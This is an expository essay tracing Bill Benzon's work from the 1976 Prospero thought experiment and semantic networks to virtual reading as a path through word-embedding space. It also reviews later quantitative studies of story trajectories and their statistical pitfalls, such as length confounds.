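# Bill Benzon's Prospero project and virtual reading, and how they led to his view of language models

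## The Prospero proposal of 1976

Prospero is a computer system that the literary scholar Bill Benzon and the linguist David Hays imagined in 1976. It would have contained a model of Shakespeare's knowledge and poetic skill, and Benzon and Hays hoped that scholars could learn how poetry works by examining what the system did as it read and wrote. Nobody built it. In a 2017 working paper, Benzon replaced it with a more modest proposal called virtual reading, in which a computer follows a text's path through a mathematical space of word meanings. From 2020 he applied the same picture to language models such as GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

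### Benzon and Hays

Benzon began a doctorate in English at the State University of New York at Buffalo in 1973. The department let students show competence in a neighbouring discipline instead of a foreign language. In *The web of knowledge model of cognition*, Benzon (2018) recalls choosing computational psycholinguistics, which made half of his dissertation a technical exercise in cognitive science. He studied under Hays. According to Saxon's (1995) obituary, *David G. Hays, 66, a Developer Of Language Study by Computer*, Hays had led the work on computational linguistics at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, from 1955 to 1968. Much of that work was on machine translation between human languages.

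At Buffalo, Hays edited the field's journal, and his student Benzon wrote its abstracts of new research. So when *Computers and the Humanities* invited Hays to review computational linguistics for humanists, he asked Benzon to draft the article. "Computational Linguistics and the Humanist" appeared in 1976 under both names and ends with the Prospero thought experiment. In *Virtual Reading*, Benzon (2017) explains that they wanted to go beyond a literature review and write something that might tempt humanists to look further into the cognitive sciences. Prospero is therefore not Hays's idea alone, though Benzon says the article's caution about dates came from Hays.

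### Semantic networks

The Prospero proposal relied on semantic networks, which are diagrams of concepts joined by labelled links. Researchers drew them by hand and could then encode them for a computer. A concept in such a network has its meaning through its position among the others. *Gavin 1.2* (Benzon 2018) gives a small example, in which a link marked "agent" joins *dog* to *eat* and another link joins *liver* to *eat* as the thing eaten. Together these links represent a dog eating liver. Further links mark *dog* as a variety of animal and *liver* as a variety of food.

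That works for concrete things such as dogs and liver, but not for abstract words, which Hays had proposed in 1973 get their meaning from stories. The standard example was charity, in which someone does something nice for a person in need and wants no reward for it. The word names the whole pattern rather than any single element of the story, and people recognise a charitable act by matching the pattern to what happened. In the network, a special link runs from the whole pattern to the node *charity*. The 1976 article contrasts this with picking out the wings of a bird, where the part is as concrete as the whole. It adds that the matching can repeat, since *reward* is also an abstract concept that needs its own pattern.

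One of Hays's students, Brian Phillips, turned the idea into a working program. He defined tragedy as a good act that results in the death of the person who does it, and tested the program on stories about drownings. The story of a man who drowned after rescuing his son fitted the definition, while that of a man whose car took a wrong turn and plunged into a river did not. The program could not process ordinary English, so Phillips had to supply each story in network notation, along with facts any reader would assume, such as that the driver was inside the car when it went into the water.

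### Sonnet 129 as a path

Benzon's own test piece was Shakespeare's Sonnet 129, "The expense of spirit in a waste of shame", which he analysed in an article for the journal *MLN*, also in 1976. He gives a simplified version of the analysis in *Gavin 4* (Benzon 2018). In his analysis, a loop of three episodes underlies the poem, running from desire to sex to shame and back to desire, and the words take the reader around it. Line 4 ("not to trust") belongs to desire. Line 5 goes to sex with "enjoyed" and straight on to shame with "despised". Line 6 returns to desire and moves forward again, and line 10, "Had, having, and in quest to have", runs through the loop backwards.

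The simile of the swallowed bait in lines 7 and 8 has the same structure as the loop of lust, since an animal sees the bait, swallows it and goes mad. But the simile also includes a hunter who laid the bait on purpose, and he has no counterpart in the loop. Benzon suggests that this prepares the reader for the final couplet, which also stands outside the loop. "All this the world well knows" refers to the entire sequence as one object, and the diagram shows this with the same kind of link that defines charity.

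Benzon (2017), in *Rejected @NLH! Part 3*, compares the network to a road map and the poem to one route across it; another poem would be another route on the same map. The *MLN* article contained eleven diagrams, but Benzon never programmed the model, so no one ever tested on a computer whether it could follow the poem. Benzon (2011), in *Pursuing Lust in the Web of Language*, also acknowledges that the network describes the sonnet without explaining it. A man who says of a woman "I want her" uses the same node as Shakespeare's lines about desire do. The network shows the poem's route, but not why the poem takes that route, why it uses those words, or why the result is a poem.

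### What Prospero was to do

Prospero had a component for that missing part. The article's plan begins with a far larger semantic network representing Shakespeare's version of the Elizabethan world view, "what the poet had in his head". Benzon and Hays called this only the background. They also wanted a program to model Shakespeare's poetic competence, move through the network and produce fourteen lines of text. The world view and the poetics would together determine how the poem was organised.

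The same machinery was also meant to serve for reading. In writing, the program has to choose a path through the network and then produce the words, whereas in reading the words are given and the task is to resolve them into the network and study "the structure of the paths" they take through it. The article covers both when it says that Prospero takes the model of ideas as given and treats "the poetic act as a motion through the model". It thus described a text as a movement through an organised field of meanings in 1976, four decades before virtual reading, although the field was then of a different kind, a web of separate concepts joined by named links.

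Benzon later filled in the last step. The system would keep records of what it did, and scholars would study them afterwards to learn how the mind works. By 2017 he no longer remembered everything, so he describes this as what he and Hays "most likely" had in mind. It fits the article's stated aim, "to reconstruct Shakespeare the poet in a computer", and its modest expectations of the result. *The machine in my mind, my mind on the machine* (Benzon, 2022) quotes the article's closing paragraph, in which Benzon and Hays doubted that anyone knew what it would take to write a play as good as Shakespeare's worst. If such a machine were ever built, they expected people to discover from it "what a shallow stratum of the human essence" its design had captured.

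### From the poet to a reader

The 1976 Prospero was to simulate Shakespeare. When Benzon took the project up again in 2013 and 2014, he changed this. In the abstract of *The Prospero Project*, Benzon (2014) writes that the program must simulate a reader, and then asks, "Which reader?" The question could hardly arise in 1976, because there was only one Shakespeare. Readers bring different knowledge to a play, so Prosperos built around different readers would follow different paths.

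Benzon gave a partial answer in 2011. He held that all competent readers divide a sonnet into the same three quatrains and couplet and combine the meanings of these parts in the same order, though the meanings that individual words evoke vary from person to person. This is plausible for a sonnet, because the rhymes mark the divisions. He extended the claim to whole texts of any kind, "perhaps rashly" in his own words, but gave no evidence that readers of a long novel agree on its divisions.

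The new versions were also meant to simulate literary critics and their quarrels, which led Benzon to confront Stanley Fish's attack on stylistics, the linguistic study of literary style. Fish, a literary theorist, had made the attack in an essay of the early 1970s. *We're probably due for another discussion of Stanley Fish* (Underwood, 2017) summarises his central charge as the claim that nothing constrains the step from describing a text to interpreting it. One of his targets was the linguist Michael Halliday, who had analysed a sentence from *Through the Looking Glass*. Fish wrote that "Halliday's machine" takes a text apart, labels the pieces and puts them back as they were, and that the critic who runs it "has finally done nothing at all". He counted Halliday among those lured by "the promise of an automatic interpretive procedure".

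Benzon replied in *On Revising Prospero Yet Again* (2022), a repost of a text from May 2014, that the automatic procedure is a straw man. Suppose that a device did deliver interpretations. Nobody would have grounds to trust them without knowing how the device worked, and someone who knew that might no longer need the device. Three years later he turned Fish's complaint around: if a model of comprehension can take a sentence apart and reassemble it without a hitch, the model has succeeded. (He then assumed that by "automatic" Fish meant "computerized", but Benzon (2018) acknowledges that Fish does not ascribe the procedure to a computer.)

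I think this answers Fish less than it changes the subject, and Benzon more or less accepts as much.

Benzon wrote in a 2014 abstract that computing will not yield automatic interpretive procedures. A critic cannot use a semantic network to determine which reading of *Othello* is right. Benzon and Fish disagree about whether computational work is worthwhile without such procedures. Fish kept to his view, and in *If You Count It, They Will Come* he calls the wish for insight into human expression by "scientific" means futile. Benzon saw Prospero's value in the knowledge people would need to build it, and after that in the record of its inner steps.

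Benzon insisted on the inner steps because correct answers alone would prove little about Prospero's understanding. Prospero might read *Much Ado About Nothing* and correctly answer who Hero is and how she is related to Beatrice, but some students can do the same without having understood much of the play, so researchers would have to look inside. But if Prospero really were a robust simulation of a human mind, Benzon asked, wouldn't they need its permission to open it up, and have to stop if it refused? He had known of this problem for some time but left it out because it seemed to him "both obvious and beside the point". It is still awkward for the plan, because a more faithful simulation would yield more valuable records but make taking them harder to justify.

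### Why nobody built it

Benzon privately expected Prospero within about twenty years (twenty or thirty in one retelling). The guess was more reasonable than it now looks. A few years earlier Terry Winograd, a graduate student at MIT, had written SHRDLU, a program that could discuss a small world of toy blocks in typed English and move them on request. Hays refused to name a date, having watched machine translation lose its funding in the 1960s after its promoters promised too much. The article says that its authors have "no idea how long it will take to reach Prospero".

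By the mid-1980s the approach had collapsed, and Benzon gives several reasons. The programs were brittle, so a small error anywhere could bring down the entire system. They also faced combinatorial explosion, in which the number of alternatives to consider multiplies at each step until the computer runs out of time. The need for common-sense knowledge made both problems worse. Every text leaves things unsaid, as with the driver in the river, so people had to spend many hours entering the missing knowledge by hand, and each addition gave the program more possibilities to search.

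Faster machines might ease some of these faults in the technique, but Benzon's other reasons are more fundamental. He came to think that a useful Prospero would have to simulate the brain, which he and Hays had barely begun to think about in 1976. He also decided he had been wrong to think a model of language would be enough, because a Shakespeare play draws on nearly every aspect of being human. In a 2014 open letter to Willard McCarty, a scholar of humanities computing, Benzon added that too little was known about literature itself. He had gone to Buffalo to work on Coleridge's "Kubla Khan" but never managed to make the method fit the poem. Sonnet 129, which he had taken up as a warm-up exercise, was the last literary text to which he applied the method in full.

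### Words as points in a space

The methods that displaced hand-built networks begin by counting which words appear near each other, which a computer can do without understanding them. Benzon (2018), in *Gavin 1.1*, traces the idea to a memorandum on translation that Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation wrote in 1949. Weaver imagined reading a book through a mask with a slit one word wide. Someone who sees only "fast" cannot tell whether it means rapid or motionless, but the meaning becomes clear if the slit is widened to show enough words on either side. In 1954 the linguist Zellig Harris described the same connection between meaning and context across the whole language. *Oculist* and *eye doctor* appear in almost the same surroundings, while *lawyer* appears in different ones, so a difference in meaning goes with a difference in neighbours.

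In an invented example, *oculist* occurs near the words *eyes*, *prescription* and *court* 8, 5 and 0 times, *eye doctor* 7, 6 and 0 times, and *lawyer* 1, 0 and 9 times. Each list of counts is a word vector, also called an embedding, and its numbers are coordinates in three-dimensional space. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For counts like these, it ranges from 0 (no shared neighbours) to 1 (the same neighbours in the same proportions). It is about 0.99 for *oculist* and *eye doctor*, and about 0.09 for *oculist* and *lawyer*.

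Real systems use very large collections of text and far more neighbours, and many of them compress the result to a few hundred numbers per word. The vectors lie in a many-dimensional space called a semantic space, where words that people use in similar ways are close together. Benzon takes his example from the literary scholar Michael Gavin, who computed such a space from seventeenth-century English. Gavin found *trampled* and *hoof* near *foot*, as one would expect, but also *regiments*, *dragoons* and a cluster of numbers. *Foot* very often meant infantry then, and the numbers gave the size of the companies. The method gives each word one vector whatever its context, so both senses share a single point.

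The computer can do all this without knowing what a foot is, which Benzon illustrates with a cipher. If every letter in the collection is replaced with the next one in the alphabet, so that "dog" becomes "eph", the program will compute exactly the same geometry from the gibberish. In 2017 Benzon thought that the order in the space comes from the people who wrote the texts, so that the space reflects in some way the structure of their minds. Martin Kay, who had worked with Hays at RAND, was less impressed by statistical methods. In 2005 he called them an "ignorance model", a stand-in for all the knowledge of the world that nobody had managed to put into a computer.

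Benzon observed in 2018 that a semantic space, which models how words are distributed, is static, whereas the hand-drawn networks of the 1970s were meant to capture the process of a person understanding or producing language over time. The space holds the positions of words but no route among them. A reading requires a text that moves through the space, which Benzon had set out to supply in 2017.

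## Virtual reading as a path through semantic space

Benzon finished the first version of *Virtual Reading* in September 2017 and built much of it from posts he had written that August for his blog, New Savanna. He took his examples from Shakespeare (*Othello*, *The Winter's Tale* and *Much Ado About Nothing*) and Joseph Conrad's *Heart of Darkness*. The second version, from October 2018, is 37 pages long. Benzon reported on New Savanna (2018) that he added Augustine's *Confessions* to this version because he had discovered Andrew Piper's statistical study of the book.

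In a virtual reading, a computer slides a window of N words along a text from beginning to end and records where the words in each window fall in a semantic space. The proposal keeps the 1976 idea of a text as movement through a field of meanings, but a program computes the field instead of a person drawing it by hand.

### The emblem of *Heart of Darkness*

The idea grew out of a narrower problem about one phrase in Conrad's novella. The sailor Marlow, who travels up an African river to reach the ivory trader Kurtz, recalls him saying, "My Intended, my ivory, my station, my river, my—". The Intended is the woman in Europe whom Kurtz means to marry. Benzon calls the phrase the story's emblem because it brings together the main meanings of the whole text. A fiancée, a commodity, a trading post and a river have little to do with one another in ordinary usage, but the phrase connects them as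 things Kurtz claims to own.

Benzon had already argued through ordinary literary criticism that the phrase is central to the story. On 15 August 2017 he proposed to compute its centrality. Each distinct word in the novella would become a node in a network, and the length of each link would depend on the distance between its two words in a semantic space. He was looking for a small-world network with the phrase as its keystone. In such a network, a few links between distant clusters make it possible to get from any node to any other in a few steps.

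A colleague, playing the traditional critic, asked why anyone needed a computer to prove what a critic could already see. Benzon admitted on New Savanna (2017) that he had no response to critics who would seriously ask this. His own reason for using a computer was that he did not know what "central" meant. Critics talk about the inside of a text and its surface, and about reading it closely or from a distance, but he thought there was very little behind this imagery. A distance in a semantic space is at least definite, though computing it would not settle whether it is what critics have had in mind all along.

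At the end of the 15 August post, Benzon briefly suggested that if one can calculate a central point for the emblem, one can do the same for any other stretch of the text, and so could start at the beginning and keep going. He developed the idea eleven days later in *Virtual reading as a path through a multidimensional-dimensional semantic space* (2017), which became a chapter of the working paper.

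### From word vectors to a trajectory

Benzon describes the procedure in words, but it is easy to put into symbols. Let w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on be the words of the text in order, and let v(w) be the vector of the word w. The simplest central point is the average, so the centre of the window that begins at word i is

cᵢ = (v(wᵢ) + v(wᵢ₊₁) + …) / N,

with N vectors in the sum. The trajectory is the series c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on. A text of T words yields T − N + 1 such points if the window advances one word at a time.

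Three measurements cover most of what Benzon wanted to ask:

- The step length, |cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ|, is the distance the centre moves when the window advances.
- The spread is the typical (root-mean-square) distance of the words in the window from their centre. Benzon asked how the volume that these words span expands and contracts, and the spread is a simple substitute for that volume.
- The distance from the emblem is |cᵢ − e|, where e is the centre of the emblem's own words.

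In an invented two-dimensional example, a reading moves from *river* at (0,4) to *station* at (4,4), then to *ivory* at (4,0) and *Intended* at (0,0). These points are the corners of a square, and the centre of the whole phrase is (2,2).

| Window | Centres | Step length | Spread | Distance from (2,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 1 | (0,4), (4,4), (4,0), (0,0) | 4 | 0 | 2.83 |
| N = 2 | (2,4), (4,2), (2,0) | 2.83 | 2 | 2 |
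| N = 4 | (2,2) | none | 2.83 | 0 |

The same four words produce a path along three sides of a square, a shorter path with one corner, or no path at all, depending only on N. With N = 4, the phrase is at a point where none of its own words are, and in a real semantic space an unrelated word might well be there.

Averaging also discards the order of the words inside the window. With N = 4, all twenty-four arrangements of the words give (2,2). With N = 2, some of the order survives because it affects which words share a window. Reading *river*, *ivory*, *station*, *Intended* gives (2,2), (4,2) and (2,2), a path that leaves the centre of the phrase and comes back. Conrad's order is the reverse of the table's, so it gives the table's three points in reverse.

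When the window advances by one word, one word drops out and another comes in, so the step length is the distance between those two words divided by N. A wide window therefore always produces short steps, and the smoothness of a path is weak evidence about the text unless one compares it with the path of the same words in random order.

Real phrases are messier than the square. Five of the emblem's nine words are "my", and they dominate the average if the analyst keeps them. If the analyst removes them, as people commonly do with very frequent words, the centre no longer reflects Kurtz's claim to possession, which joined the four nouns.

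Gavin, whose semantic space of seventeenth-century English Benzon discussed, met a related problem in a line of *Paradise Lost*. He combined *space*, *evil*, *abstracted* and *stood* into one vector and looked for the words closest to it. The search returned neighbours of the other three words, but not *abstracted* or its neighbours. *Notes toward a theory of the corpus, Part 2* (2018), another of Benzon's posts, quotes Gavin's explanation that the word was "just too idiosyncratic" for its neighbours to reach the top. Benzon had hoped to learn how an emblem holds unlike things together, but averaging their vectors may lose the most unusual ones.

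Intuitions from two dimensions can also mislead. The HathiTrust Research Center's *Semantic Phasor Embeddings* describes how most points in very high-dimensional spaces end up about equally far from one another. This makes it hard to tell points that are close for an interesting reason from points that are close by chance.

Benzon considered three windows without choosing one: a single word, about ten words (roughly the length of the emblem), and a syntactic unit such as the sentence. He noted that sentences vary a good deal in length. In a footnote he also raised the idea of "thought vectors", each representing a whole thought and not just a word. "I don't have answers to these questions", he wrote, and suggested trying different approaches.

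### What Benzon wanted the path to show

*Heart of Darkness* has 198 paragraphs. The latest edition of Benzon's working paper on the novella, *Heart of Darkness* (2025), puts its length at roughly 38,000 words. The emblem first appears in paragraph 103, the longest, near the middle of the text. It appears once more, in paragraph 148, and Kurtz dies in paragraph 156. Before paragraph 103, the reader knows little of Kurtz but his name. In that paragraph Marlow sums up Kurtz's life and, as Benzon pointed out on New Savanna (2011), the reader first hears of the Intended, who does not appear in person until the very end.

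So Benzon expected the path to enter new regions of the space at paragraph 103. The paragraphs on either side of it describe the wounding and death of Marlow's helmsman, which should occupy another region. He wondered whether the path returns there when Kurtz dies. The word "dead" occurs in both places, but also in others. Benzon had also counted how often "Kurtz" appears in each 500-word stretch of the text, and found that the name's frequency rises and falls in a roughly regular rhythm. He wondered whether the path has a similar rhythm, and whether that rhythm begins early in the story, before anyone mentions Kurtz.

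Benzon also asked whether tragedies share a characteristic trajectory, whether comedies do, and whether a path could reveal ring composition, in which the parts of a text mirror one another around a centre (A, B, C, B, A). Ring-form texts have no obvious markers, so he often recognised a ring only after working on a text for some time. In a ring's trajectory, the last window should be close to the first, the second-last close to the second, and so on inwards. Benzon asked what it would count against if the computer did not find this pattern in a text he believed to be a ring, ring composition or virtual reading, but he did not answer. Someone would have to decide this before running the test, or else no result could count against either. It would be best to start with texts whose ring form is undisputed.

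An example from December 2018 shows how easily one can find a ring by eye. In eighteen lines of *Paradise Lost*, Satan comes upon Eve, forgets his malice for a moment, then remembers that this pleasure is not for him and hates again. Benzon noticed that some of the words Gavin had highlighted appear in the order *pleasure*, *evil*, *abstracted*, *evil*, *pleasure*, which is a perfect ring. But Gavin had also highlighted *sweet*, which occurs twice before the centre, and including it breaks the symmetry. Gavin told Benzon that he had put these words in bold mostly to make his graph easier to read. Benzon acknowledged that he was "only eyeballing these paths using selected words", and the example is a good argument for computing the path from all the words.

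People can't visualize a path in several hundred dimensions, so Benzon also needed to project it onto two or three. For *Heart of Darkness* he suggested a plane with Africa–Europe as one axis and male–female as the other. One way to construct the first axis is to subtract the vector for *Africa* from the vector for *Europe* and measure how far each centre lies in that direction.

The idea of using such oppositions predates virtual reading. Benzon had once written to the neuroscientist Walter Freeman that a critic could score every line of "Kubla Khan" as plus, minus or zero on oppositions such as human and natural, or auditory and visual. The sequence of scores would give the poem's path through a few dimensions. Freeman replied, "Not crazy, Bill, but technologically challenging!" Benzon tells this story in the working paper to show that the computer would not replace the critic. He thought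 the critic's descriptions were essential for adjusting the model and choosing projections.

Whatever the axes, the space lacks the connections between words that make the emblem interesting, because Conrad's story creates them. In general English, *river* has no special tie to Africa, *station* is likely to be near words about trains, and *intended* is mostly a verb form. A space computed from colonial writing of the 1890s would probably help with *station*, but it would still give every word one position, fixed before the story begins.

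Benzon ran none of these computations. He wrote that he lacked the technical skills, but he thought something along these lines should be feasible. What was missing, in his view, was "will and, above all, intellectual imagination". In January 2026 he returned to the proposal in *Rough Notes on Virtual Reading, On literary study in the Fourth Arena*, which is largely a transcript of a conversation with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's summary of the notes still describes it as possible "in principle" to map a text as a path through embedding space.

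### Twelve books and their long memory

The physicist Enric Álvarez-Lacalle and three colleagues had already computed something similar in a 2006 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Benzon came across the article on his hard drive between the two posts of August 2017 and thought he must once have skimmed it. An earlier version, *A quantitative analysis of concepts and semantic structure in written language*, analyses twelve books in English, including *War and Peace*, *Moby-Dick*, *Hamlet*, Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* and Einstein's popular book on relativity.

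They built each book's space from that book alone. After removing very common words and rare ones, they counted how often each pair of remaining words occurred close together, typically within 100 words. Frequent words will often be neighbours by chance, so they also calculated the count expected in a random book, R = 2dm₁m₂/L, where d is the distance allowed, m₁ and m₂ are the two words' counts, and L is the length of the book in words. In a book of 100,000 words, two words that occur 50 and 20 times should come within 100 words of each other about twice. If they do so ten times, the excess is 8, and dividing it by the square root of R gives a score of about 5.7.

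Álvarez-Lacalle and colleagues then used singular value decomposition to extract the strongest patterns from the table of scores. They kept between 25 and 300 patterns per book and called them concepts. In *Moby-Dick*, the first concept gives most weight to words such as *whale*, *ahab* and *starbuck*. The fifth gives most weight to words from indoor scenes, such as *bed*, *room*, *queequeg* and *landlord*.

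These patterns served as the axes of the space. The researchers cut each book into successive windows of 150 words, each a "window of attention" meant to represent what a reader holds in mind, and gave each window a position in the space. (The published article gives the length as about 100 words, and the results changed little as long as the window was at least that long and not much longer than the distance used for counting pairs.) They then measured how similar two windows' positions tend to be when a given amount of text separates them.

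The similarity faded slowly, following a power law. In *Tom Sawyer* the exponent was 0.5, so the correlation halved each time the distance quadrupled, and it remained detectable over more than a thousand words. Shuffling all the words of a book eliminated the correlation.

To find out where the correlations came from, Álvarez-Lacalle and colleagues made artificial books. They divided an empty book into parts, the parts into smaller parts, and so on down to units of about 100 words. For each word of the original, they picked parts at random on every level and concentrated the word's occurrences in them. The result was gibberish, but it had the same kind of power law as the original. They concluded that the correlations originate in the hierarchy of chapters, sections and paragraphs. The experiment shows only that such a hierarchy is enough to produce them, and something else could have the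 same effect.

The gibberish shows that a path can have orderly large-scale statistics even when the text tells no story. Benzon would therefore need to compare any interesting shape with artificial texts like these before reading a plot into it. The Weizmann Institute, where some of the researchers worked, took the study to imply that our minds decipher the hierarchy encoded in a text, but the experiments were on books and involved only a hypothetical reader.

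Benzon wanted to know where the path goes at paragraph 103 and whether it comes back, whereas the power law describes how fast similarity fades, averaged over all positions in a book. The average also doesn't seem to separate kinds of writing, since the exponents for fiction run from 0.36 for *Don Quixote* to 0.92 for *Hamlet*, and those for the three non-fiction books from 0.30 to 0.75. To compare the routes of several tragedies, Benzon would need one space for all of them, because a position in the *Hamlet* space has no counterpart in the *Moby-Dick* space. But a common space misses connections that a single book creates, such as the one between Kurtz's river and his Intended, which a space built from *Heart of Darkness* alone might pick up.

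### Statistical and network semantics

Benzon thought the path would reveal something about a text's structure, though not its meaning. He did not expect even a successful virtual reading to give the computer "anything like an understanding of the text", or to simulate a mind, which the 1976 Prospero was supposed to do. Much of the information that a simulation needs is absent. He counted it in the proposal's favour that people could actually carry it out.

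In 2018, Benzon explained what is absent more fully in a series of posts on Gavin's work, which he collected as *Computation, Semantics, and Meaning*, with virtual reading as an appendix. Gavin had called his own method "computational semantics". Benzon preferred to call it "statistical semantics" and kept "computational semantics" for the networks he had learned from Hays, though he conceded that the older work had no standard name of its own. "Network semantics" is a clearer name for that work, since both kinds use computers.

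Statistical semantics relates words to one another, while network semantics is meant to show how a meaning is put together. A semantic space may place *charity* near *alms* and *generosity*, which is true and useful, but those positions don't give the story that Hays's network spells out. Benzon's own example on New Savanna was a puzzle that the literary scholar Ryan Heuser was working on: eighteenth-century novels often contain more abstract words than seventeenth-century romances. Statistics can find the abstract words and their neighbours, but Benzon thought that explaining what makes a word abstract requires an account of how its meaning is built.

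Likewise, a step in a network follows a labelled link, such as the one from an action to its agent, whereas a step in a semantic space has only a length and a direction. In the passage from *Paradise Lost*, Satan's pleasure is pure at the start, and at the end he knows that he cannot have it. With one vector per word, both uses of *pleasure* are at the same point. A wider window would separate them, because *hate* appears near the second, but the path would still not show who is denied the pleasure or that the denial brings back the hate.

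Benzon still thought the statistical approach had some value. He compared it to working out how an engine runs by listening to its noise, and he compared network semantics to building toy engines to hear what noise they make.

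## What the paths of texts have shown

When Benzon proposed virtual reading in 2017, the literary scholar Andrew Piper had already mapped the course of one book through a space of words. Piper's "Novel Devotions" (2015) is about conversion stories and starts from Augustine's *Confessions*. The work has thirteen books, and Augustine converts to Christianity near the end of Book 8. Piper supposed that such a profound change would require a new way of speaking, which a computer could detect in the vocabulary.

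### Augustine's thirteen books

Piper used multidimensional scaling to place the thirteen books on a flat map, so that the distances between them matched the original distances as nearly as possible. Books 1 to 10 were close together, while Books 11 to 13 were far from them and from one another. Book 13 lay back towards the first ten, and a standard statistical measure grouped it with them.

The long leap comes not at the conversion but between Books 10 and 11, where Augustine turns to the nature of time and the opening of Genesis. That change of topic would be enough to produce the leap, though one could answer that only a convert would have changed the topic that way. The map can't show which explanation is right.

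Piper then devised two measures and applied them to 450 texts. One is the difference in language between the first and second halves of a text, and the other is how much more varied one half is than the other. Neither depends on the order of the chapters within a half, so they compare the halves as wholes and don't trace the text's path from chapter to chapter.

In 2018 Benzon read the map as a path, which Piper had not quite done, but he found the path crude. *Virtual Reading, Phase 2* (2022) compares it to directions for driving from New York to Los Angeles that name only Pittsburgh, St. Louis and Denver. Benzon wanted to know what he would see if the text were divided into pieces of 1,000 words, paragraphs or even sentences, and whether the path enters the last three books' region of the map before the text reaches those books. He granted that Piper might have no use for the added detail.

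There is some evidence that chapters are too coarse a unit for tracing a text's path. *A decomposition of book structure through ousiometric fluctuations in cumulative word-time* (2022) tracks the words of each book on two scales of meaning (power and danger) and compares the curves with those of shuffled text. The curves of shorter books show only a general trend. Those of longer books also rise and fall, typically once every few thousand words regardless of length. An analyst needs at least two points per cycle to detect such a wave, and a single book of the *Confessions* runs to several thousand words, so taking one point per book could miss it.

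### Speed, volume and circuitousness

Benzon noticed that Piper's search for similar texts was a formal one, because it looked for the same geometry in whatever region of the space a text happened to occupy. Toubia, Berger and Eliashberg (2021), in *How quantifying the shape of stories predicts their success*, applied this kind of analysis to almost 50,000 texts. They cut each text into windows of roughly equal size, averaged the 300-number vectors of the words in each, and took three measurements of the resulting path:

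- Speed is the average step length.
- Volume is the size of the smallest ellipsoid that contains all the points, adjusted for the number of dimensions.
- Circuitousness is the length of the path divided by the length of the shortest route that has the same start and end and visits all the same points.

The invented square of Kurtz's words illustrates the last measure, circuitousness. The order *river*, *station*, *ivory*, *Intended* follows three sides of the square, a distance of 12. No shorter route exists, so its circuitousness is 1. The order *river*, *ivory*, *station*, *Intended* follows two diagonals and one side, a distance of about 15.3, so its circuitousness is 1.28.

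Measuring circuitousness would not help Benzon find ring composition. If A, B and C lie on a straight line, a text that runs A, B, C, B, A has a circuitousness of 1, the same as a text that never turns back.

Toubia and colleagues compared the three measurements with IMDb ratings of films and television episodes and with citations of academic papers. Each figure below is the change in ratings or citations associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in a measurement.

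| Measure | Films (rating out of 10) | TV episodes (rating out of 10) | Papers (log of 1 + citations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | +0.048 | +0.072 | −0.125 |
| Volume | 0 | −0.082 | +0.095 |
| Circuitousness | 0 | +0.006 (not significant) | +0.070 |

By these figures, speed goes with about 12% fewer citations for papers, volume with 10% more and circuitousness with 7% more. The effects on films and television are very small. The researchers controlled for the number of words, the topics and much else, so length and subject alone don't explain the results. Their explanation is less convincing, because they expected fast texts to be more exciting but harder to follow, which would have fitted a positive or a negative result for speed equally well.

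In television episodes, the effects of speed and volume came from movement late in the episode. Laurino Dos Santos and Berger (2022) likewise found in *The Speed of Stories* that audiences prefer narratives that start slowly and move faster later. Both findings are closer to what Benzon was looking for because they depend on where in the text the movement happens.

Books seem to differ from films. Piper and Toubia (2023) studied 2,348 books published since 2001 and found that readers favour books that cover a greater distance at a lower speed. Non-linearity, their measure of how far a book departs from a direct path, was strongly associated with imaginative writing but had only a very weak, negative link with success.

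### Why length is a confound

Zimmerman (2026), in *Semantic Novelty at Scale*, reports what looks like a much stronger connection with success. He analysed 28,606 books from before 1920 and used downloads from the online library Project Gutenberg as the measure of readership. For each paragraph he computed a vector e and compared it with m, the average of all the paragraphs before it:

novelty = 1 − cos(e, m).

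This reduces a path through 768 dimensions to a curve of single numbers, which doesn't show the path's direction. A story could move from Africa to Europe without any change in novelty if both settings are equally far from the average of what came before.

Zimmerman measured circuitousness as the total rise and fall of this curve divided by the difference between its first and last values. Its correlation with downloads was 0.41, but only 0.11 once he controlled for the number of paragraphs.

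Circuitousness tends to rise with length because each paragraph adds to the total change, while the difference between the first and last values need not grow. If novelty changes by 0.1 at each step and the first and last values also differ by 0.1, a book of 201 paragraphs has a circuitousness of 200 and a book of 401 paragraphs has 400, even though the second book's path is no more winding. In Zimmerman's data, circuitousness correlated with length at 0.93. Longer books also had more downloads (a correlation of 0.37), so circuitousness would correlate with downloads even if readers didn't care how winding a book's path was.

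The figure of 0.11 is itself unsteady. The usual formula for removing the influence of z on the correlation between x and y is

(r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

Zimmerman's correlations give a result of about 0.18. A result of 0.11 would require a correlation between length and downloads of about 0.40 instead of 0.37. He may have calculated the figures on slightly different sets of books. When a measure is nearly identical to length, a small change in the inputs greatly changes what remains after controlling for length.

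None of this refutes the 2021 result for academic papers. Toubia and colleagues divide by the shortest route through the same points, which also grows as a text gets longer, and they controlled for length as well. (Zimmerman writes that they did not test circuitousness against success, but they did so in all three domains.)

After controlling for length, Zimmerman found that the best predictor of downloads was volume (0.32 for all books and 0.19 within fiction). Volume is the variance of the novelty curve, which he interprets as the amount of semantic territory a book explores. Variance is an imperfect measure of this, because a book that stayed equally far from its own average throughout would have none, however much territory it covered. He acknowledges that downloads also reflect fame and course reading lists. In *Semantic Novelty Trajectories in 80,000 Books*, Zimmerman (2026) found practically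 no correlation between novelty and readers' ratings of quality (−0.002).

The curves may reveal more about authors than about readers' enjoyment. In *Narrative Fingerprints*, Zimmerman (2026) used whole-book figures such as speed and volume to identify each book's author, and did significantly better than chance for 43% of authors, which is different from being right 43% of the time. Patterns within chapters worked far better, identifying authors at thirty times the rate of chance, which supports Benzon's call for smaller units. But with hundreds of candidates, thirty times chance may still mean only a few correct answers in a hundred, and an author who always writes in one genre could be recognisable by genre alone.

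### Different spaces, different paths

A path also depends on the space that the researchers choose. *GraphLit* (2026) represents successive blocks of a novel in a way that includes the changing network of its characters. Genres differed much less in circuitousness with these representations than with other embeddings. Juvenile fiction was the only genre that was more circuitous than detective stories both with and without the character network. Whether a book had been in the system's training data also made a small difference, so part of the measured path came from the model rather than the novel.

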